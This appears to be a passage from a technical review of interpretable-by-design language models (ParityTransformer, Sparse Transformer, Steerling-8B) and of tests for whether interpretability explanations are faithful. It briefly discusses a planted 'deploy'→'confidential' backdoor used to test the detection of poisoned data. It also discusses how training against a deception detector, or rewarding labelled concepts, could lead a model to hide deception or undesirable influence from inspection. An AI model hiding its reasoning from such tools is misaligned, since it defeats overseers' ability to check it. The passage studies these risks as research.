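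Takahashi and colleagues' results don't support their claim that accuracy on standard benchmarks is "largely on par" with the dense models. The largest model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing.

The design makes it easy to follow a feature through training, because the same coordinate can keep its meaning across layers and checkpoints. In one model, coordinate 894 responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers early in training, but later did so in nearly all layers. With SAEs, a researcher would have to fit a new dictionary to each checkpoint and then match features across dictionaries.

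### Computing a dictionary instead of storing it

A TopK language model has only as many features as its hidden state has dimensions, while an SAE's dictionary is usually many times wider. The ParityTransformer, which Mack and colleagues introduced in July 2026, puts a wide dictionary in front of every MLP layer.

Learning such a dictionary at each layer would take too much memory. With 32,768 directions of 2,048 numbers each, one dictionary has 67 million parameters. An encoder and a decoder of that size at each of 24 layers would add 3.2 billion parameters to a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fetching these parameters is also slow. A chip fetches stored weights efficiently when many tokens use them at once, but a rare feature may be active on a single token in a batch.

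Mack and colleagues therefore fix the directions in advance and compute each one from its index number whenever the model needs it. They assume that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because training can adapt the rest of the model to that set.

The computation uses parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. For example, with two-bit indices and vectors of four numbers, each position in the vector corresponds to a fixed choice of the index's bits. The value at that position is −½ if those bits contain an odd number of 1s, and ½ otherwise.

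| Index | Position 1 (checks no bits) | Position 2 (first bit) | Position 3 (second bit) | Position 4 (both bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 01 | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| 10 | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| 11 | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

Any two of these directions are perpendicular. For example, the dot product of 01 and 11 is ¼ − ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 0. The dictionary also includes the four directions that each use a single position, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), so it has eight directions for four numbers. Each of these additional directions has a dot product of ½ or −½ with every direction in the table.

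At a width of 2,048, the whole rule fits in 2,048 rows of 22 bits and can generate about four million directions. Two directions are nearly perpendicular if their signs differ in about half of the positions. Mack and colleagues guarantee this with a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes, which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. No two directions in the dictionary have a dot product above about 0.04 in absolute value, compared with 1 for identical directions.

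### Finding the active features

Computing directions saves memory, but comparing the activation vector with all of them would still take a lot of arithmetic. The 1.3-billion-parameter model searches in stages instead:

1. Treat each of the 2,048 numbers in the vector as the score of a first-level feature. Keep the 16 largest, ignoring signs.
2. Find the "children" of those 16 features. Flipping certain bits in a parent's index gives the index of a child, and the same list of flips applies to every parent.
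3. Score each child by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation vector. Keep the best 32.
4. Multiply the directions of all 48 active features by their scores and add them up. Rescale the result to the length of the original vector and pass it to the MLP.

The flips make the scoring fast. In the small example, flipping the first bit turns 01 into 11. Multiplying the signs for 01 (+, +, −, −) by the signs for 10 (+, −, +, −) gives the signs for 11 (+, −, −, +). Because the sign patterns for the flips are the same for every parent, the chip can score all the children with an ordinary dense matrix multiplication.

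One of the smaller models has a third level and about 131,000 directions. Its 32 active second-level features have 256 children each, so the last stage scores at most 8,192 candidates. The drawback of this shortcut is that a feature can't be active unless one of its parents is, no matter how well its own direction matches.

Some features have larger scores than others on almost every token, so choosing active features by raw score would leave the others out. Subtracting each feature's average score and dividing by its standard deviation prevents this. Suppose one feature's scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and another's average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they score 11 and 3 on some token, their adjusted scores are 0.5 and 4, so the second feature ranks higher because its score is much more unusual for it. Without this adjustment, as many as 90% of features stopped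 being active during early experiments, but none did with it. Some features should be rare, so it would be wrong to force them all to be active on a similar share of tokens, as is often done with the sub-networks in models that divide their work among many of them.

Layer normalisation could scale back up the activations that SoLU had shrunk, but rescaling can't restore a feature whose activation is exactly zero. The MLP receives only the 48 features as input, so it can't respond to anything else. Features can be positive or negative, and the two signs usually have unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues count each sign as a separate feature when they interpret the model.

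The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained at about 80% of a dense model's speed with the bottleneck and at about 30% with a learned dictionary of the same size.

### How the ParityTransformer compares with a dense model and an SAE

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens of educational web text, and compared them with dense models of the same shape that had reached nearly the same loss. The 1.3-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

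| | Parity | Parity with two extra losses | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 20 billion | 3 billion |
| Loss | 2.808 | 2.842 | 2.828 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 38.5% | 37.6% | 37.0% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 31.1% | 26.4% | 29.3% |

At 200 million parameters, the best ParityTransformer reached a loss of 3.133 after 20 billion tokens, and the dense model reached 3.135 after 2.1 billion. The architecture can therefore match a dense model at these sizes, but it needs far more text, and Mack and colleagues estimate that training it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute.

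Most of the interpretability tests used the middle model in the table. One of its extra losses rewards features whose scores vary a lot from token to token, and the other keeps the bottleneck's output close to its input. This model does worse on LAMBADA than the dense one, so the claim that ParityTransformers match dense models on every measure doesn't hold for the version with the best evidence of readable features.

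For comparison, the researchers fitted a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE to the middle of the dense model. The Matryoshka SAE learns smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing: can a few features identify a property of the text? | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automated interpretability: do written descriptions predict when features are active? | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

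The ParityTransformer did slightly better on probing and clearly worse on automated interpretability. It also had almost no feature absorption, a common fault in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that a more specific feature covers. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S might be inactive on "short" because "short" has its own feature. Someone relying on the general feature would miss some of the cases it seems to describe.

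Mack and colleagues tested steering by changing features to move the model's writing towards 100 concepts, such as religion and space, and had another language model rate the results. The ParityTransformer reached a higher peak score for expressing the concept, about 0.23 against 0.18 for the comparison model, and its writing stayed more fluent as the steering got stronger. Later bottlenecks may help by discarding the parts of a change that don't match any active feature. The average effect was weak in both models, though, since the scale runs from 0 to 2 and 0.5 means "very subtle hints" of the concept.

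The causal test measured how many features the researchers had to edit to change an answer. One task was to switch the next word from "she" to "he" after a prompt such as "The nurse said that", and the other two involved choosing the right name and choosing a later year. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three, with the smallest advantage on the name task, which depends mainly on attention. Counting edits favours the ParityTransformer, though, because a single edit can replace one feature with another, which takes two edits in an SAE. The year task also had only 17 to 23 usable prompt pairs per run.

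Features built into a model can also save the work of training SAEs. Mack and colleagues trained the small ParityTransformer to write "confidential" after "deploy", then used its features to search for 100 of the documents that had taught it to do this, mixed in with 12,800 clean ones. The features did about as well as SAEs fitted to every layer of the same model. Neither method was precise enough to find bad training data reliably.

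### The Sparse Transformer

The Sparse Transformer, the small model of children's stories that Korznikov and colleagues released in October 2026, has a simpler design. It applies TopK to the MLP's own neurons, so no separate dictionary is needed:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out are the layer's two weight matrices. In the main model, each of the five layers has 8,192 neurons, and at most 8 of them are active on a token. Every thousand steps, training resets neurons that are almost never active. The model is mainly meant to provide known features for testing SAEs and transcoders.

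Korznikov and colleagues ran the usual automated interpretability test on 100 random neurons per model:

| Model | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 |
| Dense model with the same MLP width | 0.667 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 0.605 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

Width alone made little difference, so most of the gain comes from sparsity. When the researchers inspected 20 random neurons by hand, they found a specific meaning for each one, including planning verbs, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story. But the comparison is with a dense model's neurons, so it doesn't show that the sparse neurons are more readable than an SAE's features would be. On this kind of test, the ParityTransformer did worse than SAEs.

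The circuits were small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping 11 neurons and setting all the others to zero preserved 95% of that probability, while removing those 11 cut it to a fifth. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons preserved 95%, and the median was 12.

Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

loss = 1.70 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

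where M is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number of neurons kept. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider brings it back down. This is a much gentler tradeoff than TopK language models face, perhaps because the residual stream stays dense. It may not continue indefinitely. In the widest models with 8 active neurons, 23% of the neurons were almost never active.

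### Attention, connections and scale

Adding sparse features before or inside an MLP leaves attention unchanged. Mack and colleagues tried placing their bottleneck before attention as well. The loss was similar but the features were harder to interpret, so in the final design attention still reads the full, dense residual stream. The Sparse Transformer's circuits consist only of MLP neurons, with unmodified attention carrying information between them, so they can't explain why the model attended to "hungry". Sparse attention of the kind Draye and colleagues train might fill part of this gap. *Prototype Transformer* describes a more radical change, replacing attention with learned vectors that gather information from the text over different time scales. Some of these vectors come to represent concepts people can name, such as "woman".

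Knowing which features are active also doesn't explain how one leads to another. On any one token, the Sparse Transformer has at most 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of active neurons between two layers, which a researcher could check. But the pairs change from token to token, and 67 million are possible. In the ParityTransformer, the sparse features feed into an ordinary dense MLP, whose neurons can mix all 48 of them. Gao and colleagues address this problem more directly by giving each neuron only a few connections, though their weight-sparse models are even more expensive to train.

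Evidence from large models is scarce. The largest model with exact zeros is the ParityTransformer, at 1.3 billion parameters, and Korznikov and colleagues say their model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. Of these methods, only SoLU has been tried at a much larger scale, and its benefit shrank there. At 50 billion parameters, people found a plausible meaning for 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary ones, a gap of 9 percentage points compared with about 25 in smaller models.

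Elhage and colleagues didn't know why. The larger model's neurons may have represented more sophisticated concepts, which people couldn't recognise in the minute or two they spent on each neuron. They also warned that readable neurons wouldn't be enough. A model like GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and even a complete list of their meanings would have to be summarised before anyone could draw conclusions about the whole model.

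## Pretraining with labelled concepts

With a concept layer, developers decide before training what the features will mean, instead of working it out afterwards. They choose the concepts, label the training text with them, and train the model to represent its internal state using those concepts. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, is the most ambitious attempt so far.

### Concept bottlenecks

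A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of chosen concepts from its input, then uses only those concepts to predict the answer. To identify a bird, for example, it might first estimate whether a photo shows a red breast or webbed feet. If it gets the feet wrong, a person can correct that estimate and watch the answer change. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that this approach has worked for images and tables, but researchers have only recently begun to build language models around concepts.

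The list of concepts may be incomplete. If two species differ only in leg colour and the list doesn't include it, the model can't tell them apart. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. Another problem is leakage, where training hides extra information in the concept estimates, which is possible because they are numbers. For example, a red-breast score of 0.81 instead of 0.80 could come to signal yellow legs. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that when information bypasses the concepts, a model can be accurate while its explanations are unfaithful.

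Any list of labelled concepts for language will be incomplete, because predicting a word also depends on grammar, spelling and countless facts. Steerling therefore has unlabelled "unknown" concepts as well as labelled "known" ones. The unknown concepts preserve performance, but the more they contribute to a prediction, the less of it the labels explain.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues built a pipeline called Atlas to produce the labels. They split 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million chunks, each about a paragraph long, and had a language model write short tags for each. A chunk about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game, for instance, got tags that included "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to".

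This produced about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,700 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and used it to label 11 billion chunks (about 1.5 trillion tokens).

Nearly all the concepts describe what a text is about, such as "tenant-landlord legal relations". About 80 describe tone, and only 8 are in the category Madsen and colleagues call alignment-relevant.

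The labels are noisy. On a scale of 1 (absent) to 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central to the text), the final labels averaged 2.94. People gave somewhat higher scores than the AI judge on matched samples of the earlier tags and concepts. But the same language model wrote the tags, named the clusters and judged the results, so a test with people matters more.

Madsen and colleagues ran a human evaluation in two stages. First, nine people looked at lists of words that are unusually common in chunks with a given label. Words were compared by lift, P(word | concept) / P(word), so a word that makes up 2% of the words in those chunks and 0.1% of all words has a lift of 20. Across 100 concepts, the raters judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, to be borderline in 27%, and to be incoherent in 17%.

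In the second stage, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. The Atlas names seem to describe the labelled text well. But the study didn't test Steerling, so it doesn't show that the variable trained on a label has that label's meaning inside the model.

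### One token's score as a sum

Steerling writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the masked positions within a block in any order. At each position, 32 transformer layers produce a final hidden state h. An ordinary model multiplies h by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Steerling first rewrites h as

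h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the activation of known concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is the concept's vector. The u and U terms are the activations and vectors of about 101,000 unknown concepts. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting both sums. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position.

The output step only multiplies and adds, so each part of h̄ makes its own contribution to a token's logit. A known concept contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W), where W is the token's row in the output matrix. Suppose the text is "The landlord kept the deposit, so the tenant went to", and the next token might be "court". All the numbers below are invented:

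| Part | Activation | Effect on "court" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tenant-landlord law | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Known: tennis | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Unknown concept A | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Unknown concept B | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Residual | | | 1.2 |
| Logit | | | 7.0 |

Removing the tenancy concept while leaving the other parts unchanged would lower the logit for "court" to 3.4, but the concept may not explain why the model chose "court" over another word. If "mediation" had a logit of 5.0, with 3.0 from the same concept, removing the concept would lower that logit to 2.0, and "court" would still be ahead.

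The sum is exact for every token because the residual makes up any difference, much as error terms do in an attribution graph. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that h̄ is therefore identical to h. Unless someone edits the concepts, the finished model makes the same prediction as it would if h went straight to the output. The concept layer matters because it shapes training and lets people change parts of the sum.

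*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gave an earlier, stricter formula with no residual, which forces everything through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they kept the residual because accuracy on HellaSwag was about 31% without it, compared with 36% with it.

### Training the concepts

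Four equally weighted losses shape the model during pretraining:

1. The language-modelling loss rewards correct predictions of masked tokens from h̄.
2. The concept loss compares the known concepts' activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the loss uses the probability that the concept is present on at least one masked token, 1 − Π(1 − kᵢ). If the activations on three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.
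3. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever the labelled ones leave out of h, which makes the residual smaller.
4. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't carry the same information. It detects only linear relationships.

Training also drops out the residual at random, which discourages the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, training replaces the predicted known concepts with the true labels, always at first and half the time later in pretraining.

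### How much do the labelled concepts contribute?

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability. The concept loss stayed at 0.002, and the others changed as follows:

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of logits from known and unknown concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Overlap between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
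| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The first row combines the labelled concepts with the unlabelled ones, so it isn't strong evidence that the model relies on readable concepts. Training pushes the unlabelled concepts to reproduce whatever the labels miss, so the share could be high even if the labelled concepts contributed little. The calculation also ignores signs. If the labelled concepts added 10 to a logit, the unlabelled ones subtracted 10 and the residual added 2, the concepts' share would be 20/22, or 91%, even though their contributions cancelled out and left only the residual's 2.

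Guide Labs also reported that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This shows that the known and unknown concepts together are nearly sufficient for those tasks. Removing the unknown concepts would be a better test of what the labels contribute.

A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because nearly all of the 33,700 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in one large sample. At that rate, giving every concept the same tiny probability would also produce a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' other measure of detection, an AUC of 96.2%, is more informative. AUC is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50%. This still measures agreement with Atlas's labels, including their mistakes.

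The match between concept names and the tokens their vectors promote is better evidence. An AI judge rated this match 3.73 on average, even though no pretraining loss directly trains the vector for a legal concept to promote legal words.

In smaller models, all four measures improved with more compute, whether the model predicted the next token or filled in masked ones. Madsen and colleagues say the trend spans three orders of magnitude, but their small concept models cover only about a 30-fold range, and Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. Curves fitted to the small models predicted a concept share of 91.5% and a name match of 3.87 for Steerling, slightly better than it achieved. The curves were less reliable for overlap, where the mid-trained model scored 1.55. One curve predicted 2.16, and another, which treated model size and training text separately,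 predicted 0.62.

### What later training did to the concepts

In the final third of pretraining, the overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. Madsen and colleagues blame a schedule that eventually masked about 80% of the tokens, and they think the reduced use of true labels also contributed to the overlap.

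Mid-training used a more even range of masking proportions, added more mathematics and code, and phased out the true labels completely. It also dropped out the residual more often and limited the number of active concepts. MMLU rose by 17 percentage points, and overlap fell by 19%.

Steerling's post-training covered only instruction-following. It kept the losses that support the concept layer, but the overlap between known and unknown concepts rose to 2.86, higher than before mid-training. The paper's text calls this change a decrease, though it correctly says that the concepts overlap more. The researchers suggest that concepts in an assistant's answer may differ more from the surrounding concepts than they do in ordinary text. The rise is a concern because developers usually do much more post-training, including reinforcement learning, which Steerling has not had.

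### Steering with a concept

Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers while the model generates text. They tested this on 72 random concepts and had an AI judge rate how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. They combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is high only if both scores are high.

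| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. Even after mid-training, the overall score only about matched that of prompting the earlier model. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers added their vectors.

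Mid-training addressed this with two more losses. One trains the concept layer to register an added concept, and the other trains the model to output words typical of that concept. In a shorter comparison, this training raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by improving the quality of the text. Steering therefore depends on both the structure of the concept layer and a response that Guide Labs trained into the model.

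*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger test, with 20 prompts for each of 100 concepts. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. This is clear evidence that many concept vectors influence what the model writes.

Removing a concept is harder than adding one. Subtracting the vector for academic publishing, for example, also made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely. Madsen and colleagues therefore steer the hidden states away from the concept and lower the logits of only the tokens it promotes. Some of the effect could come from the model avoiding certain words while the underlying idea remains in it.

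Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies concept control to safety. On a set of harmful prompts, the share that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. The method suppresses concepts and overwrites the prompt's activations with those of a refusal, "I cannot help with that". Overwriting the activations could block an answer whatever had caused it, so the result doesn't show that the model's explanations had found the cause. Guide Labs says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

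### How capable is Steerling?

Madsen and colleagues say that the mid-trained model comes within about 10% of its peers on average. Their release announcement lists the approximate compute behind each one:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 |
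| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 60.0 |

The peers average 57.8, so Steerling is about 6 points, or 11%, behind. But that average includes two older models that Steerling beats. The closest comparison is LLaDA, which also learns by filling in masked tokens and used only about twice as much compute. LLaDA scores 10 points higher than Steerling, so the claim that Steerling beats models with comparable compute is only partly true. After post-training, Steerling averages 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, 26% below the average of 45.4 for five peers.

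Steerling differs from these models in its data and training as well as its concept layer, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability reduces performance. To measure that, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, with and without a concept layer, and found a small difference. They did not train a version of Steerling without the layer. The comparison also covers only small models from 2023 to 2025, so it gives little indication of how a frontier model with labelled concepts would perform.

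### What the sum leaves unexplained

The exact sum covers only the computation after the 32 transformer layers. It can show that tenancy law contributed 3.6 to "court", but not how the layers computed that tenancy law was relevant. Those layers are ordinary dense layers, with polysemantic neurons and numerous connections like those in other models.

Topic labels also explain outputs only coarsely. If the model correctly completes "37 + 58 =" with 95, an "arithmetic" concept could help explain why it wrote a number, but not why it wrote 95 instead of 85. Similarly, a concept for financial advice could contribute to both an honest recommendation and a deceptive one.

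Guide Labs offers two other kinds of explanation. The first estimates how much each token in the prompt affected a concept or an output, by gradually replacing the "no information" mask with the real token. Steerling was trained on many masks, so they are a sensible starting point, but it wasn't trained on the blends of mask and token that the method passes through. The second retrieves training text similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues state that similarity doesn't establish that a document influenced the model, though Guide Labs has described this method as tracing an answer to the documents that shaped it.

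### Training a model to look interpretable

A LessWrong commenter on the release makes a more basic objection: the concept loss could make Steerling "appear interpretable" without its concepts causally affecting its decisions. The commenter likens the loss to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of a tool meant to inspect it. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds deception, the model might become honest, or it might represent deception in a way that the detector misses. Either way, the detector would find nothing, so its output would no longer be useful evidence.

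The steering results partly answer this objection, because adding many of the concepts changes the output in the expected direction. But this shows only that a concept can cause an output, not that it caused a particular one. Steering also adds the vectors in earlier layers, whereas the explanation uses them only after the last layer. A stronger test would take concepts listed as important in the model's explanation of an answer, suppress the computation that led to them, and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

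One of Madsen and colleagues' own experiments supports the worry. When they phased out the true labels while pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the match between concept names and the tokens the concepts promote stalled near 2.6 instead of rising to about 3.7. The concept loss was therefore not enough to preserve the concepts' meanings, and the usual capability benchmarks did not reveal the problem because their results were unaffected. The match did survive in Steerling when the true labels were phased out during mid-training, perhaps because the concepts had already formed.

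Apart from the LessWrong comment, this evidence comes from Guide Labs, which developed the model and has a product to promote. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform built on the instruction-tuned version of Steerling. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so outside researchers can run the missing tests.

The comparison with a deception detector is somewhat unfair for the current model. Steerling's concept loss rewards recognising what a text is about and doesn't penalise active undesirable concepts, so training creates little incentive to hide them. That could change if post-training rewarded models for using particular concepts when they make decisions, as Madsen and colleagues propose. A model could then get the reward by moving an undesirable influence into its unknown concepts or its residual, where it would have no label.

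## Does the explanation match what the model computes?

The doubt about Steerling's concepts, that they might look right without doing what their labels suggest, applies to other methods too. A transcoder can match a layer's output by taking different steps, and a circuit can work differently once researchers have cut it out of its model. Five kinds of test can reveal such problems. From roughly the least strict to the strictest, they are:

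1. **Reconstruction error:** how far are the explanation's activations from the model's?
2. **Loss after substitution:** how much worse does the model predict text when the replacement takes over?
3. **Ablation:** is a proposed circuit enough for a behaviour, and does the behaviour need it?
4. **Random or adversarial ablation:** does the circuit hold up whichever of the other parts are removed?
5. **Prediction:** does the explanation correctly predict what the model will do on new inputs?

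Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on a similar scale. To reach the top level, an account must predict effects that nobody used to construct it, both inside the model and in its behaviour. They also warn that an account can meet a higher level without meeting the lower ones.

### Reconstruction error

Researchers usually report this as the fraction of variance unexplained:

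FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the true activation vector, ŷ is its reconstruction, and ȳ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average. McDougall and colleagues use FVU for Gemma Scope 2, but they say there is no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably.

FVU counts an error equally whether or not it matters to later layers. In Gemma Scope 2, SAEs on the residual stream had about the same FVU as those on MLP and attention outputs but raised the model's loss more. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B and adjusted their combined output with a trained matrix. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, even though the FVU was much higher. Some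 of what a transcoder learns therefore lowers its reconstruction error without helping to reproduce the model's behaviour.

A transcoder can also have very little error and still use the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. One input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up 5% of the transcoder's training data. To copy the layer's method, the transcoder would need three active features for this input, one for each 1. The sparsity penalty is lower for a single active feature, so the transcoder learned one that detects this input and outputs a memorised answer.

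A simplified version of this feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. For (1, 1, 1), it gives (1, 1, 1), as the real layer does. But if the first input falls to 0.9, the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), while the memorised feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

A layer's Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's shows the difference. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the memorised feature disappeared. He calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, because superposition probably blurs their Jacobians.

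In real models, the match is poor. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a Gemma Scope transcoder with layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The features that closely copy single neurons reached 0.3 alone, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Many of the other features also depend on the random weights the transcoder starts from. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different starting weights, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other.

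### A model whose true features are known

Nobody can check a transcoder's features against the true ones in an ordinary model, because the true ones are unknown. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues makes this check possible, because the output of each MLP layer is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

They fitted an SAE and a transcoder to the middle layer. Like the layer itself, each had 8,192 features, of which eight could be active at once. For every true neuron, they found the most similar learned feature and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

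| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average similarity to the neurons' true output vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower and its similarity 52.6% higher. This is surprising because the SAE has the easier task. Its input is the output it has to reconstruct, and that output is exactly the kind of sparse sum that SAEs are designed to decompose. But an SAE can use any set of directions that adds up to the output, while a transcoder also has to infer from the layer's input which features should be active, which rules out many wrong answers.

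The transcoder might have done better just because it has the same form as the layer. To check, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4 and 16 active features and with two other sparsity rules, using three random seeds each. The transcoder did better every time.

Even so, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the features were often well off target even though the error was only 1%. Rare neurons may explain part of this, because they count as much as common ones in the average similarity but hardly affect the error. Korznikov and colleagues also gave both tools the right number of features, which nobody knows for a real model, and they tested only one layer of a small model trained on children's stories.

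### How reliable are SAE benchmarks?

For real models, researchers rely on indirect benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six benchmarks from SAEBench, the standard collection. He reran them with different random seeds, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and tested three of them on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features.

Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly. The first starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which all the doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the SAE features most associated with gender. The second removes the features most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether recognition of that category suffers more than recognition of others.

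When the benchmarks removed 500 features, both scores fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for the artificial data from its true directions and activations. At the standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked this SAE below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Sparse probing, which checks whether a few features can identify a property of the text, was the most reliable test. But on the artificial data, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% on the simplest version, even though the SAEs' similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one.

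Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measure reconstruction, which an SAE can do well even with the wrong features. Small differences, such as the ParityTransformer's lead over SAEs in sparse probing, may therefore mean little.

Automated interpretability tests need real text, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features. Shi and colleagues raise further doubt by showing that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

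### Loss after substitution

Substitution means running the model with the replacement in place and measuring how much the loss rises. This is more informative than reconstruction error, which also counts mistakes that don't change what later layers output.

Replacing one MLP often raises the loss by only a small percentage, but that can represent a lot of lost training because loss falls very slowly late in training. The increase was less than 1% for the skip transcoders that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose fitted. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) replaced one MLP in Pythia-160M with a skip transcoder. The model then did about as well as an earlier version of itself that had seen only 25% of the training data. With an SAE on the residual stream, the equivalent figure was about 10%. These figures are rough because the loss on the test prompts did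 not fall steadily during training.

Replacing every layer is much harder. Each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations but now receives inputs that earlier transcoders have distorted. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. Modest errors at each layer could produce this result. If each replacement independently left the top prediction unchanged 96% of the time, all 18 would leave it unchanged only 48% of the time. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes the same problem in an image generator, where small errors can build up over 16 layers and four rounds of refinement.

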